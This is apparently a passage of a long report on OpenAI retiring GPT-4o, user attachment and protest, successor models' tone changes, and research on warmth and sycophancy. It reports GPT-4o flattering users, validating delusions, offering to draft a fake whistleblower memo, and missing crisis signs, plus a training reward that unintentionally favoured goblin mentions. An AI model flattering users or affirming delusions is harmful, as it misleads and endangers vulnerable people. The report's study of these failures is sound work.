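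Other parts of the reward are probably a stronger check. In the 48% example, the devoted users give the warmer answer a lead of only about 0.02 points. The penalty for undeserved praise in the earlier business-plan example was 0.5 points, about 26 times as much. Even a slight accuracy or safety signal against the warmer answer would decide the outcome. The group has the most influence when the other signals favor neither answer, such as when the only difference is a friendly opening sentence that is neither false nor dangerous.

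Developers also have a commercial reason for restraint. A reward model trained on user conversations scored replies from the twelfth version of Meta's model above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but in the live test active users engaged 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against an imperfect prediction of what people like, and afterwards tried to keep each new version's win rate in the reward model's comparisons below 65%.

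The last limit on the group's influence is time, because a retired model receives no new votes. Old ratings can stay in the training data, but they may lose their value quickly. One of Meta's reward models, trained on data up to September 2024, was tested on comparisons that annotators made over the next three months. It picked the preferred reply only 50% to 51% of the time for live chats, which is roughly chance, and 56% to 58% of the time for stored conversations. Attached users can still vote for the warmer of two answers from a newer model, but those who leave in protest stop contributing ratings.

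### Votes, return visits and protest

OpenAI learned about users' preferences for GPT-4o from votes, usage tests and the public campaigns. A devoted group has a different weight in each.

| Signal | Who counts, and how much | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and thumbs ratings | People who respond, once for every rating | Which reply someone liked at that moment | Their reasons, later effects and everyone who doesn't rate |
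| Return visits | Everyone in the test, at most once per period | Whether people came back to a version | Why they came back and what happens after the test |
| Amount of use | Everyone who was active, in proportion to their use | How much they used it | Whether the time did them any good |
| Public protest | People who post, in proportion to how much they post and how far it spreads | Reasons, demands and strength of feeling | People who are content, silent or on another platform |

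Meta's tests ran for seven days and usually gave the new model and the current one 10% of traffic each. They measured use in two ways that are easily confused. "Engagement breadth" recorded whether each user was active in each period of the test, so nobody could count more than once per period. "Engagement depth" was the average amount of activity among people who were active at all. Suppose again that one user in 1,000 is 50 times as active as the others, and that a new version leads these devoted users to double their use. Depth rises by 4.8%, even though everyone else's use is unchanged, and breadth stays the same if the devoted users were already active every day.

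A week is also too short to measure attachment. A test can show that people return to a slightly warmer version, but not how they would feel if the company took it away a year later. A stable return rate doesn't prove that attached users are satisfied either, since some may stay only because leaving is hard.

Public protest is more informative than ratings because people can say what they have lost and what they want, such as six months' notice. But the loudest people have the most weight, much as the most frequent raters do in the training data.

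The signals about GPT-4o conflicted twice. In April 2025, the flattering update did well in tests but drew public complaints. In August, overall use rose during the protest. Such conflicts are to be expected when a vote records a reaction at one moment, a usage test measures a week of use, and a protest follows a loss.

Votes, usage and protest may also agree partly because they come from the same people. One devoted user may choose the warmer answer in a comparison, return every day during a test and post under #keep4o when the company retires the model. The company might then mistake the three signals for independent evidence.

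## What OpenAI changed in the successor models

Three days after OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu for every subscriber, it made GPT-5 warmer. Over the next 14 months, it changed ChatGPT's manner more than a dozen times. Until January 2026, most of the changes made the chatbot friendlier or gave users more control over its tone. Since then, OpenAI has mostly made replies shorter, plainer and more restrained. The company credits GPT-4o's users with some of the earlier changes. There is fairly good evidence that these users influenced OpenAI's goals for new models, but no evidence that their ratings helped train those models.

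### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI can change the default tone, which affects everyone who hasn't changed the settings, or add an option, which affects only people who choose it. OpenAI records both kinds of change in its release notes, usually with a line or two of explanation.

| Date | What changed | Reason OpenAI gave | Default or option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 came with four personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd | A choice of styles | Option |
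| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 became warmer | Users found it "too reserved and professional" | Default |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant became warmer and more conversational | To make ChatGPT "more enjoyable to talk to" | Default |
| 12 November 2025 | The menu grew to eight styles, including Friendly, Candid and Quirky | To let users make replies sound the way they prefer | Option |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant kept GPT-5.1's tone | To stay "just as enjoyable to talk to" | Default |
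| 19 December 2025 | Users got separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists | Finer adjustment | Option |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant became more conversational | Smoother, more natural exchanges | Default |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant became "more measured and grounded" | Better style, and a tone that suits the conversation | Default |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant used fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases | User feedback on tone, relevance and flow | Default |
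| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant used fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" | Better follow-up tone | Default |
| 17 March 2026 | OpenAI removed the Nerdy style | A simpler menu and better replies | Option |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant gave tighter replies, with fewer follow-up questions and emoji | Less clutter | Default |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant gave fewer long or bullet-heavy replies | Easier reading and more natural conversation | Default |
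| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant adapted better when users objected to an answer | Better conversations about advice, plans and purchases | Default |
| 15 July 2026 | Paying users could write custom instructions of 5,000 characters, up from 1,500 | More room to customise | Option |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 became more focused and corrected users when agreeing would not help | More useful and consistent replies | Default |
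| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 arrived | No change of tone mentioned | – |

In August 2025, OpenAI said that a warmer GPT-5 would make small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or "Great start", or briefly recognise the user's circumstances. OpenAI distinguished this warmth from sycophancy, and its internal tests found the updated model no more sycophantic than the first version of GPT-5.

OpenAI meant the update for people who found GPT-5 cold, and it offered much less to those who missed GPT-4o itself. Altman had written on X on 12 August that the new personality should be warmer than GPT-5's but less annoying to most users than GPT-4o's, so OpenAI was not trying to copy the old model. He later told reporters, "I like the new one much better", according to a CNBC report relayed by Asianet Newsable.

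OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November as two models, Instant for quick replies and Thinking for slower reasoning. It was warmer by default and followed users' style settings more reliably. Axios noted in *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) that users had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and "openly rebelled" when it changed.

OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2 Instant's tone twice in early 2026, apparently in opposite directions. On 22 January it rewrote the model's standing instructions to make the tone more conversational, and on 10 February another update made it more measured. The February update probably changed the model itself, because OpenAI also applied it in the API, which doesn't use ChatGPT's standing instructions.

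Between these updates, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o because its improvements to personality and customisation were "now in place". Twelve days later, it changed the tone of GPT-5.2, the model that had those improvements. The new "measured" tone was not necessarily cold, and users could still make it warmer. But for people who had started moving to GPT-5.2, the new model changed three days before they lost GPT-4o.

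OpenAI described the March changes as a response to complaints about tone. The technology site 9to5Mac summarised GPT-5.3 Instant as an attempt to fix ChatGPT's "cringe" tone. OpenAI wrote that problems with tone don't always show up in benchmarks but affect whether ChatGPT feels helpful or frustrating. GPT-4o's supporters had made a similar argument about what they had lost, but OpenAI used it to justify removing caveats and teasers.

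With GPT-5.5 in May, OpenAI emphasised another way of making ChatGPT personal, which was to draw more on information about the user. For Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, the model could make better use of past chats, files and a connected Gmail account. This kind of personalisation does not require a warm tone, since a model can remember someone's difficult week and still respond to it drily. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) pointed out that the change could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT as well as its access to their lives. Altman had told reporters in 2025 that memory was the key to making ChatGPT personal, and that GPT-6 would adapt to each user.

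OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) gives an example of the newer style. A user asks whether they can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant answers yes, then covers rain, wind and temperature, warns about coastal mist and mentions that a cotton shirt might feel clammy. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer is less than half as long and focuses on the headwind. OpenAI considers this the better answer, and it surely is for a cyclist in a hurry, but someone who uses ChatGPT for company might have liked the remark about the shirt.

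GPT-5.6 addressed one old complaint, that routing could change ChatGPT's voice mid-conversation. OpenAI now uses the same model for quick and slow replies on Plus and Pro, and says asking for more thought shouldn't feel like switching to a model with its own tone. In September 2026, OpenAI also stopped automatically moving these subscribers from Instant to Thinking, though ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

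### Altman's October promise and the adult version

On 14 October 2025, Altman made his most specific promise to people who missed GPT-4o. He wrote on X that a new version of ChatGPT, due in a few weeks, would let people have a personality closer to what they had liked about GPT-4o. ChatGPT could sound very human, use a lot of emoji or act like a friend, but only if the user wanted that. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and could now safely relax most of the restrictions.

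GPT-5.1 arrived 29 days after Altman's post, with a warmer default and a style called Friendly. OpenAI's release note doesn't mention GPT-4o, but the date and the features fit his promise. Altman had named GPT-4o's appeal as a goal before the launch, which makes his post better evidence than a later explanation, since a company can always claim afterward that it listened to its critics.

In the same post, he said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults in December. That did not happen in December, and on 29 January 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was still making progress towards a version for people over 18, based on the principle of "treating adults like adults".

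OpenAI had to tell adults and teenagers apart before it could give adults more freedom. On 20 January it began rolling out age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age of the account, the times of day they are active, how their use changes over time and their stated age. Adults wrongly placed in the teenage version can verify their age with a selfie.

OpenAI's release notes for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 do not announce an adult version. According to its August 2026 post on GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the model not to take part in romantic role-play with users believed to be under 18, or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

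Only some of GPT-4o's supporters would have wanted an adult version, since a warm conversational style is different from erotica. Unfortunately for those who did, OpenAI retired GPT-4o while the adult version was still only planned. The company mentioned the plan in the post that announced the retirement.

### What "directly shaped" can mean

In that post, OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2". It said the results were a better personality, stronger support for creative ideation (roughly, brainstorming) and more ways to customise replies.

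The claim about personality fits the record best. OpenAI made GPT-5.1 warmer after users had complained, and kept that tone in GPT-5.2.

The claim about customisation is only partly convincing. OpenAI gave the Friendly style as an example, but MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025) lists Friendly as the new name for Listener, which OpenAI had introduced on the day it removed GPT-4o. Listener was ready before the protest began, so the protest can't have inspired it. OpenAI had also said in April 2025, after the sycophantic update, that users would be able to choose from several default personalities.

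OpenAI mentioned in November that it was experimenting with controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and released them on 19 December. Altman had written on 12 August that one lesson of the past few days was the need for more customisation for each user. The protest therefore probably made OpenAI go further with a plan it already had.

The claim about creative work has the least support. OpenAI's release notes for the main GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 models don't list brainstorming among the improvements. For GPT-5.2 Instant, they list how-to questions, technical writing, translation, studying and career advice. In the January post, OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because the improvements were in place, but it also said personality and creativity still needed work and promised more improvements in both.

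OpenAI has used similar wording elsewhere. In March 2026 it wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback", meaning feedback from users in general. A closer parallel is ChatGPT's Standard Voice, which OpenAI kept in 2025 because some users were fond of it. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, that it plans to retire that voice and the newer Advanced Voice on 11 December 2026. It gave the familiar reasons that almost everyone has moved to the successor and that it is applying what it learned from the old versions. Such statements may be true, but companies often use them to soften bad news, so they are weaker evidence than material from before a launch.

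GPT-4o's users could have influenced OpenAI in three ways, and the public evidence for each differs greatly.

| Form of influence | Public evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the old model available | OpenAI restored GPT-4o and gave these users' feedback as the reason | Strong |
| Setting a design goal for new models | Altman's October promise, the release of GPT-5.1 a month later and OpenAI's statement in January | Fairly good, though other causes pointed the same way |
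| Supplying preference data for training | OpenAI trains on users' ratings in general but has said nothing about ratings from this group | None specific to the campaign |

OpenAI described the results but not the method, so "directly shaped" could mean either of the last two. A manager might have read a thousand complaints and asked for a warmer model, or an engineer might have trained the model on ratings of GPT-4o's replies.

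### Whether GPT-4o's ratings trained its successors

OpenAI had a chance to collect the necessary data during the roughly six months when subscribers could use the restored GPT-4o, because each thumbs-up recorded a reply that someone liked. It could have trained a new model to imitate well-rated replies, which would have passed on GPT-4o's phrasing as well as its warmth. It could also have trained a reward model on the ratings and used that to teach the new model what users liked without making it copy GPT-4o's replies. Some emotional conversations would have been of little use for either method, because ChatGPT sometimes switched to another model during them.

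In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, partly through "better use of user signals". The Wall Street Journal connected this phrase with the side-by-side votes that had helped shape GPT-4o's manner, so the memo is good evidence that Altman wanted users' reactions to have more influence on ChatGPT.

It is much weaker evidence about GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 had already been out for almost three weeks, and GPT-5.2's release on 11 December left little time to train it differently. Any effect on training would more likely appear in GPT-5.3 and later models.

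User signals also come from everyone who uses ChatGPT, and most people may not want what GPT-4o's supporters want. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on an answer because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut in February after further tests. Similar signals could lead the company to shorten friendly digressions.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one case in which a style passed from model to model through training. It began with ChatGPT's Nerdy personality option, which used a prompt telling the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. OpenAI also trained its models to follow such prompts by rewarding replies that suited the personality. This training led ChatGPT to mention goblins often.

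After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's replies 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's staff traced it to the Nerdy style. That style produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as all the other styles combined.

The staff then compared replies to the same task with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, but it unintentionally favored mentions of goblins because they happened to appear in playful replies.

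OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also spread to replies without it. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, although from a much lower level without it. OpenAI believes later training reinforced the habit. Some of the model's own replies became examples for further training, and the search of GPT-5.5's examples found many that contained goblins or gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had after the option was removed.

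If OpenAI rewarded warmth in the Friendly style, the same process could have made the default warmer, and later models could have inherited some of that warmth without anyone choosing it. Replies from GPT-4o could have had a similar effect if OpenAI used them as training examples. But what happened with goblins may not have happened with GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI has not reported searching its training data for traces of the old model. The goblin investigation suggests that such a search is possible, at least for a distinctive phrase.

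### Other reasons for a warmer ChatGPT

Some users disliked GPT-5's tone but did not miss GPT-4o. OpenAI has not distinguished them from users who were attached to GPT-4o, and its August note mentions only "user feedback".

Competition gave OpenAI another reason to change its models. It released GPT-5.1 the month after Turley warned staff that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A warmer default was an obvious way to win back ordinary users, and OpenAI could have chosen it without any campaign. GPT-5.2 had even more to do with competition. 9to5Mac describes it as the "code red" model, with improvements for professional work made in response to Google's Gemini.

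Some users evidently liked a friendlier default, but others wanted less warmth. After GPT-5.1's release, people complained that the model was "oddly overfamiliar", which led OpenAI to start the investigation that eventually found the goblins. Later complaints about "cringe" phrasing also pushed OpenAI away from the effusive style GPT-4o was known for.

The timing in February 2026 also makes it hard to see the campaign as the main influence on tone. Posts under #keep4o peaked around GPT-4o's final removal, when OpenAI should have felt the most pressure to make its new model more like the old one. But that week it made the default more measured. In its notes on tone from March to October 2026, OpenAI described replies as more natural, more direct or better paced, but didn't call them warmer.

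The protest probably had its greatest effect between August and November 2025. It made GPT-5's coldness a public problem within hours, and Altman's promise in October shows that he was still thinking about people who missed GPT-4o. Without the protest, OpenAI would probably have made GPT-5 somewhat friendlier anyway, but perhaps later and without naming GPT-4o as a model to learn from.

### A choice of tones and a particular persona

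OpenAI's menu suits people who can say what they want. Someone who finds the default dry can choose Friendly and turn up the warmth, while someone who dislikes small talk can choose Efficient. If each of the four controls can be raised, lowered or left alone, the eight styles offered in December 2025 gave users 8 × 3⁴ = 648 combinations.

None of these combinations of settings is GPT-4o, because they guide a model with different parameters. A user may immediately recognise GPT-4o's habits, such as when it tends to joke, but be unable to describe them. OpenAI also can't offer a control for each habit.

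Custom instructions get closer to recreating GPT-4o's manner. According to OpenAI, paying users have been able to write up to 5,000 characters, or perhaps 800 English words, since July 2026. That is enough for a name, a shared history, favourite expressions and rules for difficult moments. But some people who tried to move their companions found that a description doesn't always bring back the old manner.

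These tools may be enough for someone who only wants warm replies. But for the campaigner who named GPT-4o "Rui", another model's friendliness may only have been a reminder that the model wasn't Rui. Choosing warmth from a menu could make this worse for some people, since it reminds them that the affection is a setting. Others will hardly think about the setting once the conversation starts.

The style menu can also disrupt a persona. Since 7 November 2025, a change of style has applied to every chat at once, including old ones. This is convenient for someone who wants the same tone everywhere, but a person who switches to Efficient for a work report and forgets to switch back will find their companion using that style too. When GPT-4o was in the model menu, they could keep it for one kind of conversation and use GPT-5 for another.

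OpenAI has not published how many people use Friendly, or how many of GPT-4o's users were content with it. The Nerdy style alone accounted for 2.5% of replies, which is a large amount of use at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI still removed that style and moved its users to the default, so people who rely on a style can lose it much as they can lose a model.

The models behind the menu also change quickly. Between the launches of GPT-5 and GPT-6, OpenAI replaced the generation of models behind ChatGPT's everyday replies six times in 426 days. GPT-4o alone had been the default for longer than that. People still became attached to GPT-4o although it changed repeatedly under one name, so a persona can evidently survive some updates, but each new generation puts it at greater risk. OpenAI also removed models it had partly designed for GPT-4o's admirers, including GPT-5.1, which left ChatGPT on 11 March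 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o.

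## Warmth, flattery and harm: what was measured and how it changed OpenAI's course

OpenAI was making its newer models friendlier while trying to remove behaviour that had made GPT-4o dangerous for some people. GPT-4o had encouraged delusions in some users and missed signs of crisis in others, yet many of its supporters said it comforted them. Whether a successor could comfort users without endangering them depends on how much the same behaviours caused both effects. Researchers have tested parts of this question, mostly with simulated users and often with versions of GPT-4o other than the one people lost access to.

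### Whether GPT-4o was more empathetic

Campaigners often called the newer models cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether those models had less empathy than GPT-4o. They expected GPT-4o to score higher, but it didn't.

They compared three OpenAI models through the API: GPT-4o, the small GPT-5 model GPT-5-mini, and the reasoning model o4-mini. They had first run o4-mini by mistake in place of GPT-4o and kept the results.

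A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. They included panic attacks, a recent bereavement, a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the chatbot, and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. Each scenario was a fixed script of ten messages in which the user disclosed a problem, pressed for advice, grew more attached and reached some resolution. Keeman and Keeman ran every script five times with each of three models, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. All three models got the same short instructions to be "warm, helpful, and honest" about their limitations.

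An automated system called EmpathyC, which uses a language model as the judge, then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures.

| Measure | Weight | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 15% | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Reliability | 15% | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Consistency | 10% | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 |
| Recognising a crisis | 30% | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 20% | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
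| Boundaries between user and AI | 10% | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |
| Overall | – | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The models' average empathy scores were within 0.1 points of one another. If the models were equally empathetic, chance would produce differences at least this large in about one in nine studies (p = 0.115). In the mental health scenarios, the newer models scored slightly higher than GPT-4o.

The models differed more clearly in how they handled danger. In a random pair of conversations, one with each model, GPT-5-mini was 36 percentage points more likely than GPT-4o to be the better one at recognising a crisis. GPT-4o had an equally large advantage in the safety of its advice.

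The overall averages hide some of the worst replies. When the 17-year-old described self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis recognition on the second and third replies, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. With the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the start to 4 by the eighth reply. GPT-5-mini's weakness was giving advice too readily. With the user who had panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for safety of advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

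Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so people remembered the occasional brilliant one. They also suggest that its consistent refusal to give medical advice may have felt like care.

The study doesn't establish this, mainly because it didn't test the models that users were comparing. It used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, not the 2025 version from the app. It also used GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model in the API that succeeded o4-mini. GPT-4o's successor was gpt-5-main, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published at launch.

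The instructions may also have hidden a difference between the models. A model that is warm by default and one that is warm only when asked will look alike if both are told to be warm. EmpathyC's empathy score measures how well a reply recognises and validates feelings, which a model can do in a fairly dry tone. Someone who missed GPT-4o's playfulness could therefore be right that it had gone, even if the score stayed the same.

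The scores give little support to the idea about memorable replies. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63), and o4-mini's varied most. The median was also 9 out of 10, so few replies could score far above it, and extra variation mostly means more poor replies.

EmpathyC belongs to the first author's company, and the researchers had not yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. The scripted users also couldn't respond to what the model wrote, so no rapport could develop. The crisis results still deserve some weight, because clinicians who worked with OpenAI found the same kind of improvement in GPT-4o's actual successor.

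### How much less GPT-5 flattered people

OpenAI tested the latest version of GPT-4o against gpt-5-main on a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and were likely to draw out a bad reply. GPT-4o's sycophancy score was 0.145 and gpt-5-main's was 0.052, which is 64% lower. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

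This comparison covers the right models, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the grader overlooked some kind of flattery, the training would not have discouraged it, and a test with a similar grader would not have found it.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested both models independently of OpenAI, in the ChatGPT app as well as through the API. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of psychosis or mania, or had discovered some pseudo-scientific theory. For the app tests, research assistants copied messages between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT by hand. They graded 20 replies in each conversation for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back.

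In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, with each instance weighted by its strength. In one conversation about a vaccine conspiracy, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake official denial. But GPT-5 was only slightly better at the helpful behaviours, and it still flattered the user nearly once per reply.

Both models suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth reply and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is safer if a user's condition is getting worse. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described the opposite pattern, in which ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

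Kirgis and colleagues had only 14 conversations for each model in each setting, and their graders agreed only moderately. The difference in harmful behaviour is large enough that I still expect it to hold up, at least for conversations like these.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app and suggested outside help only a fortieth as often. The app's standing instructions may explain some of this difference, as may routing, if another model answered some of the sensitive messages. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the app and the API for four newer chatbots and, according to its title, found differences there too. A test that used only the API, such as Keeman and Keeman's, may therefore be a poor guide to what people experienced in ChatGPT.

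The API version of GPT-5 also changed between tests. In mid-August 2025, it showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed. The most likely cause is OpenAI's 3 October update to improve ChatGPT's responses to distress, assuming the update also changed the API version. If so, the GPT-5 that people found cold in August was not especially safe, and a cooler tone alone does not prevent a chatbot from encouraging delusions.

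### Whether warmth can come without flattery

A reply can be warm without being sycophantic. A friend might say, "I'm sorry, that sounds like a horrible evening, but I think you owe her an apology." But training a model to sound like a friend may also teach it to avoid such criticism.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) provides evidence that warmth training can have these effects, but does not show that every warm model must be less accurate. It is cited in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026). The warmer GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 may be a counterexample, if OpenAI's own sycophancy tests are right.

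Sycophancy can also be hard to recognise when no fact is at stake. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, tests for social sycophancy, which roughly means protecting the user's self-image. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one test, a model reads each side of the same quarrel in a separate conversation. If it tells each person they did nothing wrong, it is agreeing with whoever is talking to it.

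People may come to depend on such agreement. Ibrahim, Cheng and others reported in another 2026 paper that sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel "more effortful and less satisfying over time". Attachment would then partly reinforce itself, because people who find it more tiring to talk to friends have another reason to return to the chatbot.

Some researchers think tests for sycophancy can be too broad. Isley and colleagues (2026) distinguish engaging with someone's view, which they call receptiveness, from deferring to it. A developer who penalised both would make a chatbot less flattering but also dismissive.

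*FIGS* (2026) shows this happening in eight current models. The researchers used 390 scenarios in which a model could be sycophantic and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. Under ordinary instructions, most models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. The researchers then told them to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell clearly in every model, but all eight also failed more often to give validation that the user deserved. The increase was statistically clear in five of them:

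| Model | Failures to validate, ordinary instructions | Failures to validate, accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |

About half of the new failures were severe. GPT-4o's supporters were therefore describing a real risk when they complained that a less flattering chatbot could also be less kind. But the same instruction reduced kindness much more in some models than in others, so the connection between warmth and flattery is probably not fixed. A single instruction is also a crude way to change behaviour, and training on examples of both mistakes might better separate warmth from flattery.

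Another 2026 paper by Ibrahim and colleagues reports that warning labels changed how people perceived sycophantic AI, but not how much it influenced them. Adults who choose a flattering model after being warned about it may therefore still be more affected than they think, even if they sincerely say "I know it flatters me."

### Crisis cases and lawsuits

A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. One of the three was Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after talking with the chatbot.

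The count can't show how common such crises are. Reporters learn about only some cases, and many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis even without it. But coincidence is a poor explanation for some of the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues point to published transcripts in which chatbots cheerfully encouraged delusions and harmful behaviour, much as GPT-4o did in their tests.

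Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's testing was badly inadequate for detecting the kind of behaviour that could lead to such a death. A complaint gives only one side's account of what caused the harm and who was responsible. By the time Kirgis and colleagues published their study in April 2026, there had been multiple lawsuits over harm linked to chatbots.

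GPT-5 was already out when the lawsuit was filed, so the suit can't have prompted OpenAI to make the model less sycophantic, but it may have sped up the company's next steps. On 26 August, the day the Times reported Raine's death, OpenAI wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to explain its safety plans earlier than intended. The changes it promised included better protection in long conversations and easier access to emergency services.

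### How attachment became a safety measure

OpenAI knew by August 2024 that users might become attached to GPT-4o. In the model's safety report that month, it included a section on emotional reliance and noted that some early testers had used language that might indicate a bond with the model, according to *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact*. A year later, the company still had no standard test for emotional reliance. It wrote in GPT-5's system card that emotional dependency was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare.

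In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests for future models. It defined the problem as signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so fondness for ChatGPT alone does not count as a safety concern.

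OpenAI also estimated the percentage of users who showed signs of serious problems in a given week. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, cited these estimates alongside Altman's statement that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The table uses that total to convert the percentages into numbers of people. The last column comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who compared replies from GPT-4o and the new GPT-5 in difficult conversations.

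| Sign OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

The Decoder put the total at about three million people a week, roughly the sum of the three groups. OpenAI noted that the groups overlap, so this sum counts some people more than once.

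The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. Suppose 1,000 of every million users have an unhealthy attachment. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the estimate would be almost twice the true rate. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and said its figures could change materially. Even if the estimate were several times too high, hundreds of thousands of people would still be affected.

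OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the 15 August version of GPT-5 gave an acceptable reply in 50.7% of the new test's emotional reliance cases, and the 3 October version did so in 97.6%. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August score was bound to be low and is weak evidence of how the model behaved in ordinary conversations.

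The August version was the one OpenAI had made warmer after the protest. It is unclear whether that warmth encouraged reliance, because OpenAI did not publish a score for the cooler version of 7 August. OpenAI found that the update was no more sycophantic, but a chatbot can encourage someone to depend on it without flattering them.

OpenAI published an example of the behaviour it wanted. A user writes that they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what other people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. A clinician might well approve of this reply, but someone who had confided in GPT-4o for a year might take it as a rejection.

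For the first time, a reply could lose marks in a standard OpenAI safety test for strengthening the kind of bond that many campaigners wanted to keep. The test measures the quality of the reply, not its later effect on the person, so a model could score 97.6% while its users became lonelier, and a failing reply could help someone through a bad night. Experts also don't always agree on what a good reply is, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

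In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" was blunter, calling GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoping it would die soon, according to Wu. The post was later deleted, and one employee's opinion isn't company policy, but it didn't help persuade campaigners that OpenAI took them seriously.

### Messages that GPT-4o did not answer

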